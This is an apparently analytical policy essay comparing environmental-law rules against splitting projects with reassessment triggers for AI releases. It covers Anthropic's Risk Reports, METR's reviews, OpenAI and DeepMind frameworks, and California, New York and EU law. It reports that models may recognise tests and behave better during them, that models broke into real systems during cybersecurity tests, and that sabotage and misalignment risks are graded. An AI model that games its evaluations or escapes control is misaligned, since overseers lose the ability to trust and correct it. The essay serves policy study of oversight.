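California has its own environmental review law, and its courts have been stricter about splitting. In *Bozung v. Local Agency Formation Commission* (1975), a landowner wanted the city of Camarillo to annex 677 acres of farmland for development. The annexation involved no construction, and the developer would need further approvals before building. The California Supreme Court still required an environmental report at that stage. It reasoned that a developer could otherwise split a large project into many small ones, each with little effect, that together might be disastrous.

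*Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988) held that an environmental report must cover a later expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first stage and would probably change the project's scope or its environmental effects. The University of California, San Francisco planned to move research laboratories into a 354,000-square-foot building. Its report covered only the 100,000 square feet it could use at first, because a state agency was renting much of the rest. The university had already said it expected to take over the remaining space, so the court found the report inadequate.

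Foreseeability matters much more under this test than under *Seven County*. The university would have failed the test even though the first laboratories were usable without the expansion. A first stage with independent utility makes sense by itself, but other stages may still follow.

European law addresses a slightly different danger, that a size limit will exempt every project in a long series. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the Court of Justice reviewed Irish rules that required assessment of peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares. Six sites of 40 hectares would have escaped assessment, although together they covered 240 hectares. The court held that Ireland had to prevent developers from avoiding the law by splitting projects. It also held that ignoring cumulative effects could let all projects of a certain type escape assessment even if together they were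 likely to have significant effects.

*Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07, 2008) applied the same principle to Madrid's M-30 ring road, which the city was rebuilding through separate projects. The Court of Justice said the city could not avoid an assessment by dividing the work. It left a Spanish court to decide whether the projects had to be assessed together, based on factors such as how close and similar they were and how they interacted. Since the peat ruling concerned the combined effect of many sites, it can also apply when each site is small and run by a different company. The American rule against segmentation, however, usually requires a link between the projects beyond their combined damage.

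### A numeric trigger for changes to a factory

The problem also arises under the US Clean Air Act, where the limit is a number. The owner of a large industrial plant needs a special permit for any change that significantly increases emissions, and usually has to install strict pollution controls. For sulfur dioxide, a significant increase is 40 tons a year or more.

Suppose a factory makes two changes that each add 25 tons of emissions a year. It needs the permit if regulators count the changes as one project, because the total of 50 tons is over the 40-ton threshold, but not if they assess each change separately. The emissions are the same either way, so the outcome depends entirely on the rule for combining changes, which regulators call aggregation.

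The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out its current approach in 2009, suspended it within weeks and brought it back in November 2018. Under this approach, the EPA combines changes that are "substantially related", meaning that they depend on each other technically or economically, or that one loses much of its benefit without the other. The EPA would probably combine a larger furnace with a faster conveyor to feed it. It would not combine a furnace with an unrelated paint line, even if the factory installed them on the same day, because it does not treat timing alone as a reason to combine changes.

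The EPA presumes that two changes made three or more years apart are not substantially related. Regulators can overcome the presumption with evidence such as a company plan to carry out the work in phases. Changes less than three years apart are not presumed to be related, so regulators still have to show a connection. The rule gives companies more certainty than the D.C. Circuit's remark about a ten-year gap between pipelines, but it also lets a company know how long to wait if it wants two changes to be presumed unrelated.

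A second calculation adds up other recent increases and decreases at the plant, generally over about five years. An owner reaches this step only if the new project exceeds the threshold on its own, so the calculation can miss a series of small changes. Four unrelated changes of 25 tons each could add 100 tons a year, two and a half times the threshold, without any of them needing the permit.

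## Can a series of small releases each pass while total risk grows?

A series of AI releases can go unreviewed in much the same way as the factory's four separate changes. A full safety assessment can take about a month, so developers don't repeat it for every update. Instead, they use a reassessment trigger, a rule that sets how much a model must change before a new risk assessment is due. The trigger compares the new model with an earlier one, called the reference model. Whether small changes can add up without review depends largely on which earlier model is used as the reference.

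### The choice of reference model

Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a new model has at least four times the effective training compute of the reference model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute adjusts it for better methods. If a developer doubles the calculation and uses a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

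The developer has fully assessed Model 0 and then makes five releases, each with twice the effective compute of the one before.

| Release | Compute relative to Model 0 | Relative to the previous release | Relative to the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Model 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 4 times, so full assessment |
| Model 3 | 8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
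| Model 4 | 16 times | 2 times | 4 times, so full assessment |
| Model 5 | 32 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If each model is compared with the previous release, the rule never triggers, even though Model 5 has 32 times the compute of the only fully assessed model. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one instead triggers the rule at every second release.

Smaller steps don't get around a rule that compares each release with the last assessed model. If each release had 1.5 times the compute of the one before, the third would go unassessed at about 3.4 times the assessed model's compute, and the fourth would trigger an assessment. Whatever the size of the steps, an unassessed model always has less than four times the compute of the last assessed one. If each release is compared with the previous release instead, there is no such limit, and five releases that each multiplied compute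 by 3.9 would increase it about 900-fold without an assessment.

A 32-fold increase in compute does not mean a 32-fold increase in risk, because one doubling might add almost no risk and the next might give novices the one piece of help they lacked. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed for this with a buffer. Its tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a sixfold scale-up away from a capability threshold, so a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next assessment with some margin left. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It dropped the fixed figure in October 2024.

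Even when a rule triggers every full assessment it should, every model can pass while total risk grows. This can happen if each assessment considers only the risk added since the last one, as it did with the fifteen small cuts to safeguards. A moving reference is good enough for deciding when to reassess, but the assessment itself has to compare the model with a fixed standard, such as a capability threshold or a limit on total risk.

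### Smaller steps at the same pace

The online essay that compared an AI developer to a careless pandemic laboratory points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk measured at each step, without reducing the total, by keeping the same pace but taking smaller steps. Suppose a developer's work over one year adds 6 in 10,000 to the annual risk, and a regulator allows each release to add at most 1 in 10,000. Three equal releases would each add 2 in 10,000 and fail, while twelve would each add 0.5 in 10,000 and pass.

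The essay suggests limiting how fast risk may rise, which its author had not seen anyone propose. Both schedules would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 on each year's increase. But a developer that kept to this limit for ten years could still add 10 in 10,000 to the annual risk, so annual risk would also need a ceiling. The risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues propose could serve as one, since it restricts the level of risk per year.

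The essay also argues that risk grows faster with several developers, so that if ten companies each raise it by 1% in a month, it rises by 10%. Adding the increases this way can be roughly right for accidents and loss of control, but the total can be far too high for misuse, where the risks of interchangeable models overlap.

The multiplication is more convincing if the companies overtake one another, each releasing a model slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one so far. The increases in danger then accumulate even for misuse, and ten companies make ten increases in the time one company would take to make one. If each company uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline, it counts only the increase from its own model.

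### Anthropic's changing reference

Anthropic's triggers have been closer to the safer version of the invented rule. Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this test if it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

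The six-month condition covered improvements that compute figures can miss, such as better prompting or software that helps a model work through long tasks. Anthropic tracked these by calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. If an assessment put a model just below a capability threshold, the officer could also tighten the compute condition by permitting less than a fourfold increase before the stricter safeguards were in place.

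The interval was originally three months. Anthropic extended it after finding that the short schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Its latest round had also finished three days late. A shorter interval leaves less room for unassessed growth, but it can make each assessment worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the two numeric conditions with Risk Reports every three to six months and a judgment about models deployed between them. If a new model was "significantly more capable" than the models in the latest Risk Report, the company had to publish a discussion of it. Each new model was therefore compared with the same earlier models until the next report, so small capability gains between reports counted together.

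In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic instead compares a new model with all the models whose relevant risks it has publicly analyzed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document it publishes alongside a model) or elsewhere. The change seems to date from version 3.3 in May 2026, which Anthropic described as refining its approach to these extra analyses.

A system card can therefore change what later models are compared with. Suppose a Risk Report covers Model A, and Anthropic then releases Models B, C and D, each slightly better than the last. The system cards for B and C both analyze the relevant risks. D is significantly more capable than A but not than C. Anthropic would have to publish a discussion of D under the February wording but not under the current wording, because the comparison now includes C's system card.

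This matters less than it might seem because the reference moves only when Anthropic publishes a risk analysis. The policy therefore requires an analysis for any model that is significantly more capable than every model that already has one. In that respect, the rule resembles the invented one that uses the last assessed model as its reference.

The weak point is that a thin analysis of C could move the reference and excuse Anthropic from a better analysis of D, since the company aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards. The policy also puts no number on "significantly". A scheduled Risk Report must eventually cover D, which limits this problem. But each report may describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication, so D could be in service for about seven months before a report covers it.

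Anthropic has also used a fixed reference. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the relevant capability threshold, partly because that conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence. Because the reference stays fixed, small gains across successive releases add up and eventually trigger a report. But every new frontier model will eventually exceed a fixed reference, and the commitment will then amount to requiring a report for every frontier release.

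### When two versions count as one model

The European Union limits how far a provider can divide a model into small, separately assessed releases by defining what counts as a single model. The AI safety nonprofit METR quotes the European Commission's guidelines interpreting the EU's AI Act in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer that wants to comply with EU and California rules. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first long stage of training. Anything the same provider later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model, and the provider must assess the most serious risks continuously throughout the lifecycle.

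Under this definition, Models 1 to 5 would be one model if they all came from one pre-training run, whatever the developer called them, and five models with separate lifecycles if each came from a new run. The definition doesn't specify how much a model must change within its lifecycle before another full assessment is due.

METR's template, which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, shows how a developer might fill this gap. The developer would fully assess a model before putting it on the market and again whenever its capabilities, tendencies or conditions of use changed materially. It would reassess its most capable models at least every six months even without such a change. It could skip this reassessment in some cases, for instance if nothing has changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office, or if a more capable model is due for release in less than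 a month.

Between full assessments, the template calls for lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, after each later stage of training, and before a model gets new tools or more people inside the company get access to it. Every release in the doubling example would get at least a light test. A developer with a new leading model every two months would rarely reach the six-month deadline, so protection would depend mostly on the lighter tests and on the developer's judgment of what is "material". METR says its template might not fully comply with the Code and is not what METR would recommend if there were no regulation.

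The lifecycle definition covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf. If another company modifies the model, the Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose three companies modify an open-weight model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. None of them exceeds the threshold, although together they have added 90%.

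SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, leaves more to developers. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law also doesn't specify which earlier model to use for comparison, so a developer could apparently compare each version with the one just before it. But because it must publish its method and follow it, outsiders could at least see what it was doing and object.

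California's law counts every stage of training toward the threshold for coverage, but lets developers decide whether to add up the changes that call for a new report. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model first trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, followed by three rounds of 1 × 10^25 each, would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered.

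Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that distillation may create another gap. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with much less compute. Unless regulators count the teacher's compute too, a developer could release a student that has frontier abilities but falls outside the law.

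The gap is a little narrower than this suggests, because training a teacher above the limit makes a company a frontier developer, and if the company is large, its framework has to cover risks from using the teacher internally. It still would not have to publish a transparency report on the student, which is the model the public would use.

California is still working out how to apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's early choices to shape how it manages AI risk for years, including its choice of how detailed developers' frameworks must be. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so a loose reading of "substantially modified" could spread beyond California.

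### How well the comparison with roads and pipelines holds

An expensive pre-training run makes every later version of a model cheaper, just as the pipeline company's first upgrade made its third one cheap. This shared pre-training run is the best reason to assess versions together, and the European Commission uses it to link them. The link is harder to apply once developers train new models on the output of old ones, because nearly all of a company's models would then be related and a regulator would have to decide how close a relationship counts.

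The test of independent utility gives a less certain answer. People use each release, so each has some purpose of its own, but the D.C. Circuit did not accept customers' contracts alone as proof that a pipeline upgrade was an independent project. An update that adds a little to its predecessor and is replaced two months later resembles one part of a larger project. The case for separate review is stronger for a small model designed to run on phones, even if it comes from the same laboratory in the same month.

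Five stretches of road destroy five areas of wetland, and all of the damage remains. But if a developer releases five closed models and each replaces the one before, only the latest is in service, so adding up the full risks of all five would count four that are no longer in service. The difference between the current model and the last one that someone properly assessed still builds up. Open-weight models are more like roads, because the old copies stay in circulation.

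Environmental review is also mostly procedural, so the rule against segmentation helps decide what to study together but not how much risk to accept. That rule is a good guide for a law like California's, which mainly requires disclosure. The Clean Air Act's numeric threshold is the closer comparison for a limit on risk.

Nobody can measure a small change in the risk of catastrophe the way surveyors can measure 40 acres of wetland, which is a reason to compare a model with one from several releases earlier. Suppose a test of dangerous skills has 100 tasks, models solve about half of them, and each release solves four more than the last. If chance affects each result independently, the difference between two models has a standard error of about seven tasks, so a four-task improvement could easily be noise. After five releases the difference is 20 tasks, nearly three standard errors, which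 is hard to dismiss as noise. A developer that compared only neighboring releases could honestly report five times in a row that it had found no significant change.

The best argument against copying environmental law is that small releases can be safer than large ones. A developer can watch how people misuse one version, improve the safeguards and, if the model is closed, withdraw it, which nobody can do with a finished road. If every small release needed the same assessment as a large one, developers would have a reason to save up their improvements and release them all at once. The public would then face the whole increase in ability without any experience of the stages in between.

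How much a developer learns from seeing a model in use depends on the danger. Jailbreaks and minor accidents show up quickly, but a group that spends years on a biological weapon may give no sign of it until many more models have been released. Learning from use therefore doesn't replace the full assessment. A rule can preserve most of the benefit by letting developers release in small steps but making the need for an assessment depend on the combined changes. Environmental law has no equally easy compromise, because building the first stretches of a road locks in the rest of the route.

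### Would anyone know if a developer split releases on purpose?

Frequent releases are poor evidence that a developer is trying to avoid review, because competition, customer requests and normal software practice would all produce the same schedule. Better evidence would be an internal message about staying below a threshold, or a company splitting a finished model into several versions for no technical or commercial reason. Curl's distillation scenario is a hypothetical example of how a developer could avoid California's law. The shortcomings Anthropic disclosed in 2024, such as an assessment finished three days late, look like ordinary lapses.

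In principle, outsiders could look for releases that bunch just under a limit. If a rule applied at four times the reference model's compute and many releases came in at 3.8 or 3.9 times, the pattern would probably not be due to chance. But developers don't always publish how much compute they use. Curl notes, for example, that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for its widely used open-weight model Qwen. Outsiders also can't run this check when the trigger is a phrase such as "significantly more capable", because it sets no numerical limit.

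A well-chosen reference model makes the developer's motive much less important. The D.C. Circuit ruled without deciding whether the pipeline company had planned all four upgrades from the start. Similarly, if a trigger is based on total change since the last full assessment, small steps add up whether the developer took them to avoid review, to please customers or to be careful.

### Measuring the trend across developers

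Total risk may be growing even if no developer is splitting releases on purpose. Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, tracks risk for models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It uses benchmarks to give each model a Capability Score for dangerous abilities and a Safety Score for qualities such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. Its Risk Index is higher for models that combine strong dangerous abilities with weak safety.

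Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering had much higher capability scores than other models but were about equally safe.

The trend differed between companies. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, it rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, while for xAI's Grok it rose sharply for loss of control. A developer whose models showed no increase could therefore truthfully report a flat trend in a year when the industry's maximum reached a record.

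A yearly trend can easily be missed between releases. If the 31% rise for cyberattacks had come in twelve equal monthly steps, each would have been about 2.3%. A trigger set at 10% above the previous month would never have gone off, while one set at 10% above the start of the year would have gone off in the fifth month. The real rise was probably less even, and a single large jump could have set off both.

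A 31% higher index does not mean that a catastrophic cyberattack is 31% more likely, because the benchmarks don't measure how many people want to carry one out, how well defenders have prepared or how many people use the model. The figure also covers a year that ended before the much stronger models of 2026 came out. Concordia AI's headline figures follow the highest score so far, so they can never fall, even if every developer withdraws its riskiest model, and they wouldn't rise if ten more companies released models exactly as dangerous as the current worst.

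## What do company policies and laws count today?

Concordia AI scores models from 15 developers on the same benchmarks, so it can track trends across all of them. Company policies and laws on catastrophic risk have a narrower scope. Anthropic regularly grades the risk from all its public models and some internal ones, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify models one at a time. Laws in California, New York and the European Union rely mostly on each developer's own assessments, and the laws differ on which harms count.

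### From single models to Risk Reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy dealt mainly with one model at a time. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. New models still get their own system cards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires each report to cover every model publicly deployed on a "coverage date" shortly before publication. The report must also include an internal model if Anthropic concludes that its risks from misalignment (acting on goals its developer did not intend) or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

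The second report came out on August 14, 2026, but had a coverage date of July 15. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, so the report didn't have to cover that model, even though it was already out when the report was published.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. The company must then give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The policy doesn't specify how to combine the threats or what period the assessment covers. It reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so an attack that killed 60 people would probably not qualify.

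As described earlier, Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk, and arguments from marginal risk require extra analysis and approval. Anthropic must make its assessments for each model in scope, but it expects to analyze similar models together and must justify grouping them.

Assessing similar models as a group avoids repetition but can make the verdict ambiguous. Suppose five similar models each carry an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A verdict on the group could refer to one typical model, at 1 in 10,000, or to all five together, at about 5 in 10,000. An assessor might call either figure low, and the policy doesn't specify which one the verdict refers to.

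### The February 2026 verdicts

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff can use. It grades four threats separately.

| Threat | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside organizations that rely on them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that rapidly speeds up progress in sensitive fields | Very low |
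| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The overall conclusion is that risks are low for each of these threats. This restates the four grades in less detail and doesn't add them up. Anthropic doesn't give a number for "low", but if it meant less than 1 in 10,000, four low risks could still add up to almost 4 in 10,000.

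Adding the grades would also be hard because the threats overlap. Anthropic worries about sabotage mainly because it could make other catastrophes more likely. If sabotage raised the risk of a weapons attack from 2 to 3 in 10,000, the extra 1 in 10,000 could count toward both the sabotage grade and the weapons grade.

For each threat, Anthropic concentrates on the most dangerous models. For sabotage and automated research, it focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and covered other models more briefly. For known weapons, it examined Opus 4.6, the most capable model with Anthropic's stricter safeguards, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only baseline safeguards. Each represented the less capable models with the same safeguards.

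Assessing each model separately works fairly well for misuse, because attackers tend to pick the most useful model. It works less well for sabotage, because more models doing more work have more opportunities to cause harm. Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 covers how often a model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't add the risk from Opus 4.6 to the risk from the other models.

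Many of the numbers in Anthropic's new reports, which it described as quantifying risk, measure what models can do. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet, and all the participants made critical errors. The first group's average was about 2.5 times the second's, a little below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as a threshold for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards to Opus 4 anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

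Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, and it acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such scores how much a model would help a real attacker working over several months. The result is useful evidence about capability, but it doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

### An industry of Anthropics

For sabotage and automated research, Anthropic says its grade holds for both marginal and absolute risk. It assesses marginal risk against a baseline of other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

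A total that assumes every developer follows Anthropic's practices is hypothetical and can differ from the real one. Suppose each of five developers would pose a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year under those practices, and the risks didn't overlap. The hypothetical total would be 15 in 10,000. If one developer had weak safeguards and posed a risk of 20 in 10,000, the real total would be 32 in 10,000. Readers could learn nothing about that difference from a correct statement about the hypothetical total.

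The hypothetical is still useful. It prevents Anthropic from calling its risk low just because a competitor's model already enables the same harm, and it tests whether every developer could safely behave as Anthropic does. But a government that wanted to know the actual industry-wide risk would need information about the other developers.

Anthropic also mentions a contribution to risk outside the four grades. Its models may speed up other developers, who might not have comparable safeguards. Those developers can train on the models' outputs, infer how the models work, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that such models sell. Anthropic says this effect is hard to analyze and could raise or lower overall risk, and treats it as a caveat to its conclusion that the risks are low.

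### METR's reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's case on two of the four threats. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate report on Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. Its main concern was that models may recognize tests and behave better during them. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

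METR thought the argument also had to assume that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker protections against sabotage. Anthropic's conclusion about its own models therefore depends partly on how its customers use them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

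The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. Five employees initially chose other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

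METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any dangerous field. It also accepted the claim about a hypothetical industry of similar developers. But it warned that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.

The reviews are valuable evidence, but METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the automated research review, although it made no redactions. GovAI thinks Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

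### How the grade for misalignment changed

Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic assessed each new model separately. In April 2026, it rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, it first described the risk as "low" in the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the detailed assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

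The same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 graded the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had graded as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying traits. This is good evidence that Opus 5 was not much riskier than Fable 5, but it doesn't establish the combined risk of having both in service.

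The August Risk Report raised the grade from very low to low. Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It also graded Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 low. In November, Help Net Security reported the same grade for Claude Mythos 5.2.

None of these words corresponds to a published probability, so the change from "very low" to "low" can't be converted into a percentage increase. But greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose an assessor sees a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is about 1.1 in 10,000. If the assessor's confidence in the lower figure falls to 80%, the average almost doubles to 2.1 in 10,000, even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

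In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that the August report's arguments, if accepted, imply a very low risk, but that Anthropic chose "low" because the arguments might be wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice.

The August report also comes closer to adding risks together. It defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this total into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm expected if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards would miss.

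Expected harms can be added even if several models share a flaw, so this structure could in principle produce a total for the whole company. However, Anthropic fills it in with terms such as "low" and "very unlikely", which can't be multiplied. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its parts.

He also disputes Anthropic's claim that eight pathways to catastrophe represent the rest well enough. If a company designs its defenses around eight known pathways, the success of those defenses doesn't show that it would handle a ninth. The recent incidents support his concern about detection, since Anthropic found its own cases only in a retrospective review.

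### A flaw that a company-wide report revealed

The August report also disclosed a problem with safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic failed to run them on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

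The gap was open when Anthropic published its February grade for known weapons, which relied partly on those classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for security professionals, calls the disclosure a quiet retroactive downgrade. The number of conversations doesn't show how many involved a dangerous request, and contractors are presumably less likely to attempt an attack than anonymous members of the public. Still, this was a common cause that tests of individual models would probably have missed, because the fault lay in how the company applied its safeguards.

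According to the same review, the grade for automated research stayed at low. In February, Anthropic called that risk very low in its report's summary but low "for the time being" in the body, so it is unclear whether the later wording reflects a higher risk or just looser language.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the August report's scope because Anthropic did not include cyberattacks among its main threats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. The current policy requires such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public version.

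### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release, some internal AI agents, and significant changes to how customers can use an existing model. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It classifies models that cross its thresholds as "High" or "Critical", then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

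In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of the model as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This classification describes the model's ability before safeguards, while Anthropic's grades describe the risk that remains after them. A model that OpenAI classifies as High could therefore pose the same risk as one whose risk Anthropic grades as very low.

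Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Lower alert thresholds give the company early warning. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but no critical capability level.

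If a model does reach a critical level, the company must judge whether its safeguards make the risk acceptable. As with OpenAI, this judgment is about a particular model. If a developer has nine models in service and each has passed, neither framework requires it to add up their remaining risks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

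Under the "single incident" wording, damage from separate incidents can't be added together to meet the law's threshold. Ten separate cyberattacks that each did $200 million in damage would cost $2 billion without any of them qualifying. A developer could still estimate the probability of at least one qualifying incident across all its models, but the law doesn't require this estimate or set a limit on that probability.

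The law does restrict the baseline. A developer may exclude the risk from information only if that information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A competitor's chatbot therefore doesn't count. The law's test of material contribution, like Meta's newer wording, is broader than a "but for" test.

A large developer publishes a risk summary when it releases a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from its internal use of frontier models. This second summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. It can cover several models at once, but it leaves out the risk from customers' use.

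New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As later amended, it closely follows California's approach. Like California's law, it calls for companies to submit periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, in this case to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Officials in both states will have summaries from several companies and could compare them, but each company chooses its own methods, and neither law requires officials to calculate a combined risk.

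### The European Union and the White House

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. One report can cover several models if the safety measures for one cannot be understood without reference to the others.

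The Code goes further than the American laws by requiring acceptance criteria. For each risk, the company must define tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, allow a safety margin, and explain how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also decide whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The company chooses the criteria itself, and they need not include a probability.

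The EU's overall judgment combines different threats from one model, while Anthropic's Risk Reports consider many models but grade each threat separately. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a model's risk is 0.4 in 10,000 for each of the four threats, with no overlap. The model passes on every threat but fails overall, at 1.6 in 10,000. If a developer has nine models, each with an overall risk of 0.9 in 10,000, all of them pass, even though their risks could add up to 8.1 in 10,000.

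The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments that deal mainly with companies' internal controls. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check whether a company follows its procedures, but the announced terms do not include a risk figure for each company or the group.

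| Instrument | Models covered | Period | Harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | All public models and some internal ones | The situation on a coverage date, updated every three to six months | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | A verbal grade for each threat |
| Anthropic's system cards | Usually one new model | From release, with no stated end | The same main threats, plus other tests | A verbal grade, sometimes by comparison with an earlier model |
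| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | One model or deployment | No stated period | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | A capability level and a decision on safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | One model | No stated period | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A capability finding and, if needed, a decision on acceptable risk |
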